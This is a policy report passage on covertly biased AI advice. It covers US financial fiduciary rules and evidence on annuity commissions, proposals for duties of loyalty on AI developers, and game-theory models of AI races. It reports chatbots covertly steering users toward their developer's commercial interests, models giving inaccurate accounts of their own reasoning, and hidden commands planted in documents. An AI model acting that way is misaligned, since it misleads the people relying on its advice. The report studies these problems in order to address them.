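No law appears to require a developer to disclose how its model's advice leans. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily released evaluations of political bias, but Pradhan and colleagues could find nothing comparable for contested moral advice. Many developers also publish a *system card* or *model card* with each new model, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Betley and colleagues found that these tests can miss covertly biased advice. Recent cards for Claude models reported generally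 high honesty, but the same models gave covertly biased answers in most of the researchers' evaluations.

A rule could require developers to publish how each new version leans on a standard set of advice questions, including questions about delegation and racing. Developers should not choose the test, since they could pick one that asks models to argue assigned sides. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly argue that disclosures of purpose need to be binding and open to audit, because they depend on what a company chooses to report. The rule would also need to set a deadline for reducing a large lean, because engineers may feel less obliged to fix a lean once it has been disclosed, an effect called moral licensing.

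## Best-interest rules in finance and what they changed

Disclosure leaves clients to protect themselves, whereas a *best-interest standard* requires the advisor to make recommendations that serve the client. A *fiduciary duty* is usually stricter and requires her to act with loyalty and care for someone who depends on her judgment. Much of the evidence on such rules comes from American finance, where an advisor's duties depend on her licence, the product and sometimes the state. Economists can therefore compare advice given with and without a particular duty.

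### Four standards

Suppose a retiree with $100,000 to invest asks a broker about annuities, which insurers sell to provide an income in retirement. Two of them would suit him. The broker would earn a commission of $3,000 on one and $8,000 on the other, which also has higher annual charges.

Under the *suitability* standard, which governed brokers' advice to ordinary investors until 2020, the broker could recommend the expensive annuity as long as she had reasonable grounds to think it suitable for her customer. *Regulation Best Interest* raised the standard. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, adopted it in June 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* (2020). A broker must now act in her customer's best interest when making a recommendation, and may not put her own interest first. She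 can still take the $8,000, but she must have a reason related to the customer for recommending that annuity.

Registered investment advisers, who mostly charge their clients a fee, owe them a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 for as long as the relationship lasts. But a client can generally consent to a conflict that the adviser has fully disclosed, so even this duty relies partly on disclosure. The duty also does not guarantee good advice. Boyson (2019) studied firms registered as both advisers and brokers, and found that they put clients owed this duty into funds that shared revenue with the firms. Those funds performed worse than the ones available to people who invested on their own.

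Pension law has the strictest rule. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a fiduciary may not take payment from the seller unless she meets the conditions of an exemption. But an advisor becomes a fiduciary only if she meets all five parts of a 1975 test: she must give investment advice, do so regularly, tailor it to the client's needs, and have a mutual understanding with him that it will be a primary basis for his decisions. A broker who advises a worker once, on moving his life savings out of his employer's plan, may therefore owe him no duty under this law.

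The table applies each standard to the insurer's chatbot as well.

| Standard | Broker paid by an annuity's seller | Chatbot whose developer sells AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | May recommend the annuity that pays her more, if it is suitable | Could recommend automation to almost any firm with repetitive work |
| Regulation Best Interest | May take the commission but not put it ahead of the client's interest | Developer could sell agents but not put those sales ahead of the insurer's interest |
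| Advisers Act | Must stay loyal throughout, but the client can consent to a disclosed conflict | Managers could consent, perhaps by clicking through a notice |
| Pension law | May not take the payment without an exemption | Developer could not profit from the advice without meeting set conditions |

If lawmakers copied the five-part test, the duty might not cover a chatbot that managers consulted only once, about closing the claims department, even if that was the most important advice it ever gave them.

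### How commissions affected annuity sales

Egan, Ge and Tang (2020), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, in which the buyer's savings go into investment funds before the payments begin. Americans held over $2.2 trillion in them in 2018. The researchers collected quarterly sales data for 2,199 products from 2005 to 2020 and took the commissions from insurers' mandatory SEC filings. The average commission was about 6% of the sum invested, and the highest was 16%.

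The insurer pays the commission, so a buyer comparing two otherwise identical annuities has no reason to care which one pays the broker more. If the one with the higher commission sells better, the likely explanation is that brokers recommend it more. A commission one percentage point higher went with 18% more sales. Annual expenses one point lower went with 42% more, but buyers pay expenses every year and insurers pay the commission only once. Over 15 years, with future payments discounted at 8% a year, one point of annual expenses is worth 8.56% of the original investment. The two effects, each per 1% of the investment, are therefore

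buyer's interest: 42% / 8.56 ≈ 4.9%, and broker's interest: 18%.

Sales were almost four times as sensitive to the broker's interest as to the buyer's.

To check whether high-commission annuities also had attractions missing from the data, Egan and colleagues compared versions of the same annuity that differed only in expenses, commission and how long the buyer's money was locked up. In late 2012, for example, one version of a Prudential annuity paid brokers 5.5% and locked up the buyer's money for four years. Another paid 2% and had no lock-up, for an extra 0.05% a year. The first sold $3.18 billion in a quarter and the second $240 million. Across all such groups, a commission about two percentage points higher went with roughly 30% more sales. Annuities with higher commissions also tended to have higher expenses and worse investment options, so they were often worse for the client.

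### The 2016 rule

In February 2015 President Obama announced a rule to make everyone who advised retirement savers a fiduciary, and the Labor Department issued it in April 2016. The rule let brokers keep commissions, which some countries have banned, if their firm acknowledged its fiduciary duty, disclosed its conflicts and adopted policies to limit them. Brokers and insurers would also face a greater risk of class actions and civil penalties.

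Egan and colleagues found that sales of the most expensive 25% of annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015, before the announcement, and the first quarter of 2016, after it. Sales of the cheapest 25% fell by 9%. Firms were evidently preparing before the rule was final. In a Deloitte survey published in March 2016, 78% of brokerages and similar firms had begun planning or making changes.

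The comparison accounts for anything that affected all annuities equally, such as a bad year for shares, but not for a separate shift away from expensive products that was already under way. The researchers extended the earlier trend and found that average expenses fell well below it in 2016 and 2017 but had returned to it by early 2020. The rule may therefore have only brought forward a change that would have happened anyway.

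Sales became more sensitive to expenses after the rule. Annual expenses that were 0.1 percentage points higher were associated with 5.8% lower sales before the rule and 11.2% lower sales afterwards. But brokers kept responding to commissions. Among annuities with the same expenses and features, those with higher commissions still sold better, by about as much as before. Egan and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the rule penalised selling inferior products rather than earning commissions. A similar duty might stop a chatbot from recommending plainly bad automation projects, yet leave it favouring its developer's agents whenever the choice was close.

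The brokerage industry had warned that the rule would make advice too expensive to offer to small savers. Egan and colleagues found no sign that annuities with low minimum investments lost more sales than others, although they couldn't see how much each buyer invested. They estimate that buyers' annual returns, adjusted for risk, rose by up to 0.3 percentage points. Total annuity sales fell by 5%, so some people may have lost out by not buying. For investors as a group to be worse off, those people's returns would have to fall by more than

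0.95 × 0.3 / 0.05 = 5.7 percentage points a year,

which is a lot to lose by not buying an annuity.

In March 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, which the Labor Department had never fully enforced. Sales stayed about as sensitive to expenses through 2020. Many firms had already reorganised, and some states were considering similar rules. The study therefore measures how the industry responded to a threatened duty. It cannot separate the effects of fear of lawsuits, the disclosures and savers becoming more wary.

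### Comparing brokers across state borders

Some state courts have ruled that brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and others have not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) used these differences to study a duty already in force. It examined the 22,472 deferred annuities that one large company sold between 2013 and 2015 in counties along state borders where the duty changed. People on the two sides of a border are probably similar, but other things might change there too. So the paper also looked at advisers registered as both brokers and investment advisers, who owe a federal fiduciary duty in every state. If something else about the border affected advice, theirs should have changed as well.

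The comparison group's advice hardly changed. Relative to that group, brokers with the duty sold annuities whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher. That is a gain of about a tenth, or $250 a year on $100,000, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.47 points. Counties with the duty also had about 16% fewer brokerage firms.

Both supporters and critics of the duty could claim these results. Supporters say that it makes bad advice costly. Critics say that it burdens good and bad firms alike with lawyers and paperwork, and average advice could still improve if the firms that gave up happened to be the worst. To separate the two explanations, Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote a firm's profit in roughly this form:

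profit = *f*(*n*) × [π(*a*) − *c*(*a*)] − *K*.

Here *n* is the number of firms in the market and *f*(*n*) is the number of clients each one gets. Each firm chooses *a*, how far its advice departs from the client's interest, and earns π(*a*) per client. The *a* that earns the most varies from firm to firm. *K* is the fixed cost of being in business, and *c*(*a*), which rises with *a*, is the extra cost the duty imposes on bad advice.

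If the duty raised only *K*, some firms would leave, no new ones would enter, and the rest would have no reason to change their advice, so the best advice on offer could not improve. If the duty made bad advice costlier through *c*(*a*), firms would improve their advice and better ones might enter. The researchers therefore counted exceptionally good contracts, with returns at least one percentage point above the norm for that border, month and client's age. These made up 1.3% of brokers' contracts without the duty and 3.3% with it, an increase that higher fixed costs alone cannot explain.

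A second test, which compared annuities sold by firms operating on both sides of a border, gave less clear results. Most features of the annuities were better where the duty applied, but risk-adjusted returns were not. The researchers say this could reflect chance in which firms entered several markets.

In the full estimated model, the higher cost to firms of giving bad advice accounted for about 98% of the improvement in advice, and higher fixed costs accounted for nearly all of the loss of firms, most of them local. In simulations, stricter duties improved advice further but left even fewer firms. Banning the worst firms worked less well, because it gave the remaining firms little reason to change. If the same held for AI, removing the most biased chatbot from the market would do less than holding every developer responsible for its chatbot's advice. But fixed legal costs would fall hardest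 on small developers, and the insurer in this report might have fewer independent advisors to consult.

### Conflicted advice or none

A stricter duty can harm people if their alternative to conflicted advice is worse. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, studied this in the Oregon University System's retirement plan. Until late 2007, new members could choose a provider whose brokers advised them in person. Those who did tended to be younger, less educated and lower paid, so it is unrealistic to assume they would otherwise have picked cheap index funds.

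In November 2007 the plan stopped offering brokers to new members. It added a provider whose default was a *target-date fund*, which spreads savings across shares and bonds and becomes more cautious as retirement approaches. Of the new members who chose that provider, 65% took the default, and the kind of people who would previously have used a broker were especially likely to end up in these funds.

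Brokers' clients earned lower returns for the risk they took than target-date funds would have given them. In a working paper, Chalmers and Reuter (2018) attribute about half of the shortfall to the brokers' fees, which averaged 0.90% a year. But before 2007, one large provider's default was a money market fund, which is safe but grows slowly. Brokers' clients held more shares than similar people without a broker, which gave them a better chance of long-term growth. The brokers may therefore have helped some of them despite the fees.

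The value of a biased chatbot likewise depends on what the managers would do without it. If they would copy whichever competitor talked most about AI, they might be better off with a chatbot that favored automation but offered some useful information about claims. If they could run a small trial of the AI system beside their own clerks, that might serve them better than either the chatbot or copying a competitor. A regulator worried about conflicted advice could therefore help by making such trials cheap and routine.

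### The evidence on Regulation Best Interest

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of Regulation Best Interest on the advice clients receive. The rule took effect nationwide in June 2020, so researchers could not compare places with and without it, and markets were in turmoil from the pandemic. Morningstar (2021), an investment research company, surveyed 811 advisors that September and found differences between those paid by commission and those paid a level fee, but it surveyed them only after the rule took effect, so the results cannot show what the rule changed.

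Beforehand, Merrill Lynch said it would even out what its advisers earned from selling different mutual funds and drop a few high-fee funds, according to InvestmentNews' *The sound of silence*. The article also predicted many more pages of disclosures. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that critics faulted the regulation for giving little guidance that would directly affect advice. If those critics are right, the regulation may have raised firms' costs without doing much for their clients.

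### The end of the 2024 rule

The Labor Department tried again in 2024 with a rule that would have applied the pension-law duty to one-time advice about moving retirement savings. Insurers argued that the extra liability would make these transactions more expensive and hurt savers. Opponents also said that Regulation Best Interest and state standards for annuity sales gave enough protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026).

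Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule in July 2024. One found that it probably conflicted with the pension law, relying on a Supreme Court decision that had just ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of the law, as Arnold & Porter's *DOL Reinstates Historic Five-Part Fiduciary Test* (2026) explains. Both courts struck down the rule in March 2026. On 18 March the US Department of Labor (2026) removed it, restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans to write a replacement. The department, by then under President Trump, agreed with the challengers that the rule had imposed the duty where no "relationship of trust and confidence" existed.

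The argument about trust would matter for AI too, because a developer could say that its chatbot is a general tool that nobody agreed to rely on, even while managers consult it every day. An agency that tried to extend an old duty to chatbots without new legislation would also risk losing in court, as the Labor Department has twice done over investment advice.

### The SEC's proposal on predictive technology

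In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that came closer to the problem of AI advice. It covered brokers and investment advisers who used predictive technology with investors. Firms would have had to identify conflicts in the technology and eliminate or neutralise the effect of any that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. Disclosing such a conflict would not have been enough. DarrowEverett's *Danger, Does Not Compute* quotes the proposed test, which was whether the interaction "no longer places the interests of the firm ahead".

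An investment app might earn more when customers trade often, and its software might learn to send alerts that make them trade. Under a disclosure rule, the firm could tell customers how it makes money and keep sending the alerts. The SEC's proposal would have required the firm to change the software or its business, for instance by no longer optimizing the software for trading revenue. According to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Rules on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Use of Predictive Data* (2023), the SEC doubted that customers could give meaningful consent to such conflicts because the software was complex and they would use it so often.

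The industry objected strongly, partly because the proposal covered so many kinds of technology. PLANADVISER's *Does Anyone Support the Predictive Analytics Rule?* describes many letters demanding that the SEC withdraw the proposal. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 and said in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it did not intend to issue a final version. So nobody knows whether firms could have complied or how an inspector would have checked that they had.

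A similar rule for AI developers would cover a chatbot that had learned to promote its developer's agents, even if no one intended it. It would not cover a bias that didn't benefit the developer, because there would be no conflict of interest to neutralise.

### What made the duties enforceable

A duty of loyalty changes advice only if advisers are likely to face consequences for breaking it. With annuities, a client can show what bad advice cost him, because the fees and terms are in writing. Bhattacharya and colleagues could estimate a return for every contract in their data. Nobody can make such an estimate for a decision to automate a claims department, because the insurer has to guess how the clerks would have done. A trial in which the AI and the clerks settled the same claims would give a court firmer evidence.

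Insurers must file their commission rates, so the broker's incentive is also on record. A developer may publish the price of its agents, but outsiders can't see how much it earns from a particular recommendation. A regulator could demand the developer's accounts, which might show which customers asked about automation and then bought agents. But if a bias in the AI's advice came from training, there would be no payment to find.

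Brokerages know who their clients are, but an AI developer may not know whether a question about automation comes from an insurer's board or a curious clerk, so it may be unclear whom the developer owes loyalty to. However, a saved chat records the advice word for word, which is better evidence than two people's memories of a meeting.

Finally, clients can take a broker to arbitration or court, which is expensive for the broker even if the client loses. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that this can work even when clients do not know what duty their advisor owes them, because they can find out after something goes wrong. The share of complaints alleging a breach of fiduciary duty roughly doubled in the years after the 2015 announcement. An insurer could afford to sue a developer, but it would have to show that the chatbot's advice caused the loss, even though the insurer's own managers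 made the decision. A government that had followed advice to race would find this even harder, because it would have no financial return to calculate and would have secrets to protect.

A court could order an audit of the chatbot, which might make up for some of this. If the audit showed that the chatbot favored its developer's products, and judges accepted that as evidence of disloyalty, the insurer might not have to prove what an honest advisor would have said.

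## Fiduciary duties for AI developers

Legislators could create a new duty for AI developers instead of extending the rules for brokers. Legal scholars have worked on such a duty since 2014, at first for social networks and search engines. The latest proposals differ on who would owe the duty and when it would begin. They also differ on a case that matters greatly for advice about automation, where the developer earns no commission but gains whenever people use more AI.

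### Information fiduciaries and shareholders

The law professor Jack Balkin began the discussion in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), where he argued that some companies take on special duties because of their relationship with the people whose information they hold. Doctors and lawyers must be careful, loyal and discreet because their clients depend on them. Balkin wanted the law to require the same of companies such as Facebook and Google, whose users also depend on them and are poorly placed to protect themselves. The idea attracted both parties in Congress. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have made the idea law, according to *Balkanization on Balkinization* (Pozen, 2019) and an article Pozen wrote with Lina Khan for ProMarket.

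Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, thought the idea of making platforms information fiduciaries was probably beyond repair. Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whereas most doctors and lawyers have no such prior commitment. If users would be better off spending less time on the site but shareholders would earn more if users spent longer, Khan and Pozen expected the company to favor its shareholders. It would be loyal to users only when doing so did not seriously threaten its value. They also feared that the proposal would make lawmakers complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

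Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that this misreads corporate law. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets directors pursue profit only within the law. If a statute gave Facebook a duty to its users, directors who knowingly ignored that duty could be personally liable, even if the company profited. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already act as fiduciaries for clients while their directors owe duties to shareholders.

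The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pozen told the Los Angeles Review of Books that shareholders would keep coming first unless a reform left directors no legal choice. Tuch's reply works best for that kind of reform, and he agrees that supporters need to be more specific about the duties they want. A rule that a chatbot may not recommend its developer's agents when a contractor would serve the client better leaves directors little choice, but a rule that it must "serve users' interests" gives them wide discretion, which they may use to favour shareholders.

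### Why AI may fit better

Anthony Aguirre and colleagues extended the question to AI in 2020, calling it *AI loyalty*. Chatbots have since made the comparison with professional advisors more natural. Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that Balkin's proposal never became law because platforms lack three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by users, and user vulnerability that comes from trust. Facebook's users, for example, do not ask it to manage a problem on their behalf. But companies now market AI systems as advisors, therapists and companions, which invites people to place that kind of trust in them.

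Marks would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. A chatbot could create the duty through its words, for instance by telling the managers that it is acting as their strategy consultant. The *deployer*, the company that put the chatbot in front of them, would then owe them loyalty, care and confidentiality within that role, and could not disclaim those duties in its terms of service. The argument is strongest for products sold as advisors and weaker for a general chatbot that the managers happen to ask about automation, because they may be crediting it with an authority it never claimed.

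### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the fullest account of what the duty would demand. A developer decides how its assistant behaves, what it remembers and when to change it. Users can't inspect those decisions, and they rely on the assistant more as they confide more in it. Lange argues that this power creates a fiduciary relationship only if the developer has also undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest. Employers, for example, have power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. Lange argues that developers make this undertaking when they build an assistant that seems attentive and concerned. On this account, the developer of a general assistant already owes a fiduciary duty to a user who has used it for months, given it custom instructions and entrusted it with personal details.

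The developer would then owe four duties:

- *Loyalty* forbids it to put its own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the user's.
- *Care* requires competent judgment, and also requires the developer to look for harms that it could detect and users could not.
- *Good faith* limits its reasons for changing the assistant to ones consistent with the relationship.
- *Candour* requires it to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, both at the start and when something important changes.

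A developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't influence decisions affecting users, and if that fails, it must stop the conflicted activity. The developer of the insurer's chatbot could eliminate a staff bonus on sales of agents, but it would have to neutralise the larger conflict of selling agents at all. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for commercial targets from those who train the model, bringing in independent reviewers, recording the reasons for decisions, and making identifiable people responsible for those decisions. If the training still rewarded whatever advice sold agents, the developer would have to stop advising on automation.

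Neutralising conflicts of interest may be harder in AI than in finance. A broker's commission is separate from her judgment, at least in principle, and her firm can change one without the other. If a developer trains its model on figures such as how often customers come back, its commercial interest has helped to form the model's judgment. Lange admits that engineers don't yet have good ways to separate the two.

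Lange also holds that a conflicted decision breaches loyalty even if nobody is harmed, just as a trustee may not put trust money into her own venture even if it succeeds. Under this rule, the insurer would not have to show that automating was a mistake. But nearly every developer wants to keep its customers, so a strict reading would put nearly all of them in breach. Elsewhere Lange says that developers may weigh commercial factors as long as they don't trade away users' interests, which is a much easier standard to meet. The outcome of many real cases would depend on which reading applies.

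### A narrower duty for agents that act

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, propose a duty that would apply only when an agent acts on someone's behalf. Their example is a travel agent program that books a hotel affiliated with its developer without mentioning cheaper places with better reviews. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy the agent, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would carry at least four obligations:

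- Disclose commercial ties to other companies, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent.
- Do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- Use the data gathered only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

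Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with consumers in fields such as health care and finance, where companies already balance duties to clients against duties to shareholders. They borrow a limit from American pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The limit makes the proposal easier to pass and enforce, but it leaves out most advice. The duty would cover an agent that bought an expensive treatment for a patient, but not a chatbot that persuaded her to buy it herself.

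They also think Congress or a regulator must create the duty. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, requires the principal to control the agent, and users have little control over a developer. Marks argues that courts could recognise the duty now, without legislation. Both could be right, because Marks relies on a different doctrine, under which courts recognise a fiduciary relationship based on how one party came to depend on another. But no court has to accept that argument, and a developer could cite the Labor Department's defeats over investment advice as a reason to wait for Congress.

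### Can an AI agent be loyal?

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues doubt that agency law can apply to AI at all. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but one company may train a model, another may host it and a third may build the product, each with its own instructions. Outsiders can also influence the model by hiding commands in documents it reads. An agent must tell its principal what they would want to know, but a model's explanation of its reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. If the managers asked the chatbot whether its developer's interests had affected its advice, it might sincerely give them a wrong answer.

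Undivided loyalty could be dangerous, because a chatbot that put its user above everything else would ignore its developer's safety limits. Any workable duty therefore has to let developers override users for some reasons, such as preventing a cyberattack, but not for profit.

This argument is stronger against treating the software as the fiduciary than against the proposals above, which place the duty on companies. A company can lose money and reputation, so liability can deter it. It is still difficult to show which company caused a bias. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to a defendant that holds the relevant evidence, and keeping records that would let a court reconstruct what happened. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that the usual ways of monitoring human agents may fail when software makes decisions too quickly and obscurely for people to follow.

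### The law in December 2026

No US federal law imposes a duty of loyalty on AI developers as such. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law on transparency.

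Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to a duty of loyalty. He released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, with no other sponsor listed in the official record (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though Warner could reintroduce it.

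The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) is mainly a competition bill. It would let people send an AI agent of their choice to shop or manage accounts on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. In return, the agent would have to act with ordinary care, keep records and avoid foreseeable harm to its user. It could not manage the user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". Users could not waive these duties, even by consenting, so in that respect the duties are stricter than the one investment advisers owe. The FTC could remove a company from its register of approved providers, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

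The quoted clause does not name the provider, although the provider profits from disloyal advice. The draft defines the "custodial user agent" as the software and its provider as a separate entity. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the introduced bill as effectively binding providers and forbidding self-dealing. A court would probably agree, but naming the provider would make the text clearer. The firm also notes that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent acts without authority.

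Other senators have focused on safety. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care prohibits carelessness, so it would not by itself forbid self-interested advice, and the override might stop states from creating a duty of loyalty. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents.

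### Advice with no commission

Suppose the insurer's chatbot recommends automating the claims department with software from a company unconnected to the chatbot's developer. The developer receives no commission, but it gains as AI spreads, partly because some AI software will run on its models.

That gain can be larger than it looks. Say the insurer would spend $1 million a year on the software, 20% of such spending goes to whichever developer supplies the underlying model, and this developer has 30% of that market. Its expected revenue from the decision is

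$1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = $60,000 a year.

A developer with 1% of the market would expect only $2,000. The larger developer also makes a single choice about how to train its model for all its customers. If a slight bias toward automation persuaded 500 such firms to automate, it would be worth $30 million a year to that developer.

The proposals treat this case very differently. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026), which is included in the table, proposes that a chatbot disclose any interest that a reasonable person would think compromises it, including its developer's ownership and finances.

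| Proposal | Is the duty breached? | Who could prove it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balkin | No, unless the developer misused the insurer's data | The insurer or a regulator, from data records | Stop the misuse |
| Lange | Yes, if commercial gain shaped the training, or if the developer failed to look for a lean or hid one | An independent reviewer with access to the developer's records | Neutralise the conflict, test and disclose, or stop advising on automation |
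| Genasci Smith and colleagues | No, because the chatbot only advised, the client is a business, and no product or partner of the developer was involved | Nobody | None |
| Marks | Uncertain, because a general gain may not count as self-dealing | The insurer, in court | Probably damages |
| Erickson | Yes, if the chatbot did not mention the interest | Anyone who reads the conversation | Disclose, or decline to answer |
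| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | No, because the chatbot did not act on a large platform | Nobody | None |

Marks's answer also depends on who deployed the chatbot. If a consulting firm built it on the developer's model and sold it under its own name, the firm would owe the duty, although it might gain nothing from wider AI use and know nothing about the training. The developer, which controlled the training and had an interest in wider AI use, might owe the insurer nothing. Lange avoids this problem by assigning each duty to whichever company controls the relevant decision, so the developer would be responsible for how it trained the model.

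Erickson's rule is the easiest to check but probably the least useful, because it has the usual weakness of disclosure rules and nearly every commercial developer would disclose the same interest.

Whether the developer breached Lange's duty of loyalty depends on why the chatbot leans towards automation. The developer breached the duty if it rewarded answers that increased spending on AI, but not if the model picked up the lean from public writing and nobody noticed. Lange's discussion of flawed measures of customer satisfaction suggests how to treat a lean that is discovered later. A developer that relies on such a measure by mistake may be careless, but it becomes disloyal if it knows about the flaw and leaves it alone because it would lose business by correcting it. By the same reasoning, engineers who found a lean towards automation and kept it for the revenue would be disloyal.

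A lean that came from the developers' sincere beliefs would be harder to call disloyal, because they might not be thinking of profit and might believe they were serving the insurer well. The duties of care and candour could still apply, because the developer could have measured the lean and told its customers about it. For advice about automation, these two duties may therefore be more useful than the duty of loyalty, which gets most of the attention.

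### Proof and remedies

An audit could show that the chatbot leans towards AI, but proving that money was the reason would require the developer's training records and internal messages. A court could ease this problem by shifting the burden of proof, as Cheong and colleagues suggest. Once an audit had shown a lean, the developer would have to show that its commercial interests had not caused or maintained it.

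A general loyalty test would be weaker evidence. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* scores AI agents on 47 scenarios based on legal duties, but Loyal Agents cautions that the pass rates describe those scenarios and are not broad evidence about how agents behave. A breach of the duty of care would be much easier to prove, because a reviewer could ask for the developer's tests of its automation advice. The developer would have breached the duty if such tests were affordable and it had none.

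Agency law normally makes a disloyal agent hand over the profits and pay for the harm. Here there is no commission to hand over, and the $60,000 is only an expected gain. The insurer's loss would be as hard to prove as under a best-interest standard. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that users rarely discover this kind of steering and usually lose too little to sue over it. An insurer might lose enough to sue, but it would find the steering just as hard to discover.

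A more practical remedy would change future advice. A regulator could order the developer to correct the bias, and could bar the chatbot from recommending automation until the developer did so. None of this would protect the clerks or rival firms, to whom the developer would owe no duty.

Large customers can use contracts to protect themselves without waiting for legislation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover record-keeping and liability in their contracts with suppliers of AI agents. An insurer could buy only from suppliers that promise to be audited, and set a fixed payment for breaking that promise so that nobody would have to calculate the loss. A ministry that consults a chatbot about an AI race could demand the same terms for advice to accelerate, and have its own staff secretly check the tests.

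## When loyal advice harms outsiders

An AI advisor could meet every fiduciary duty and still give harmful advice, because those duties protect only its principal. Lange, for instance, takes no position on whether they apply to harm to society. Companies already sell agents that phone restaurants or make sales calls on a principal's behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that such an agent must stay loyal to its principal even while talking to someone else. Such loyalty is sensible for a restaurant booking, but it can do serious harm when two rivals each ask a loyal advisor whether to race.

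### Two loyal advisors

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to release a powerful AI system now or test it for another year. Each has its own advisor, which is competent, loyal and unbiased. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the two companies, with the first company's payoff listed first.

| | Second company holds back | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **First company holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
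| **First company races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second company holds back, the first earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second races, the first earns 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for the first company either way, so its advisor recommends it, and the second company's advisor does the same. Both companies race and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Removing conflicts of interest would not help, because neither advisor has one.

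### When loyalty favours restraint

Rivals often face each other more than once. Suppose the two companies make this choice every year, with no known final year, and each holds back until the other races, then races every year from then on. Let δ be the weight a company gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. If both keep holding back, each receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A company that races this year gets 4 now but only 1 in every later year, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

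3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3.

With δ at 0.9, holding back is worth 30 and racing 13, so a loyal advisor would recommend restraint.

The weight δ also has to reflect the chance that the rivalry continues. If a company thinks it has a 75% chance of gaining a lead so large that its rival can never retaliate, δ can be at most 0.25, and its advisor will recommend racing. Secrecy also favors racing. If the rival needs two years to discover that the company has raced, the condition for restraint becomes δ² ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.58. If both companies know which year will be the last, then in theory neither has any reason to hold back. Nobody can retaliate after the last year, so both race then. Neither therefore has anything to lose by racing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

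Even patient companies may race if each expects the other to race whatever happens, because racing is then the best reply. An advisor therefore also needs some reason to believe the rival will reciprocate restraint.

### Costs that neither rival bears

Suppose that each company that races also causes the public a loss of 5, perhaps through accidents. When both race, they gain 2 between them and the public loses 10. The condition δ ≥ 1/3 stays the same, because neither company bears the public's loss. Impatient companies would race even if that loss were 5,000, and patient ones would hold back only because racing hurts them too.

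When rivals earn more if both race than if both hold back, repetition doesn't protect the public, because the threat of retaliation doesn't deter racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind, known as a *Deadlock* game. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both race by developing AI unsafely and 1 each if both develop it safely. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. If each racer also caused the public a loss of 2, the total payoff, including the public's loss, would be 0 when both raced and 2 when both held back. Loyal advisors would still recommend racing, however long the rivalry lasted.

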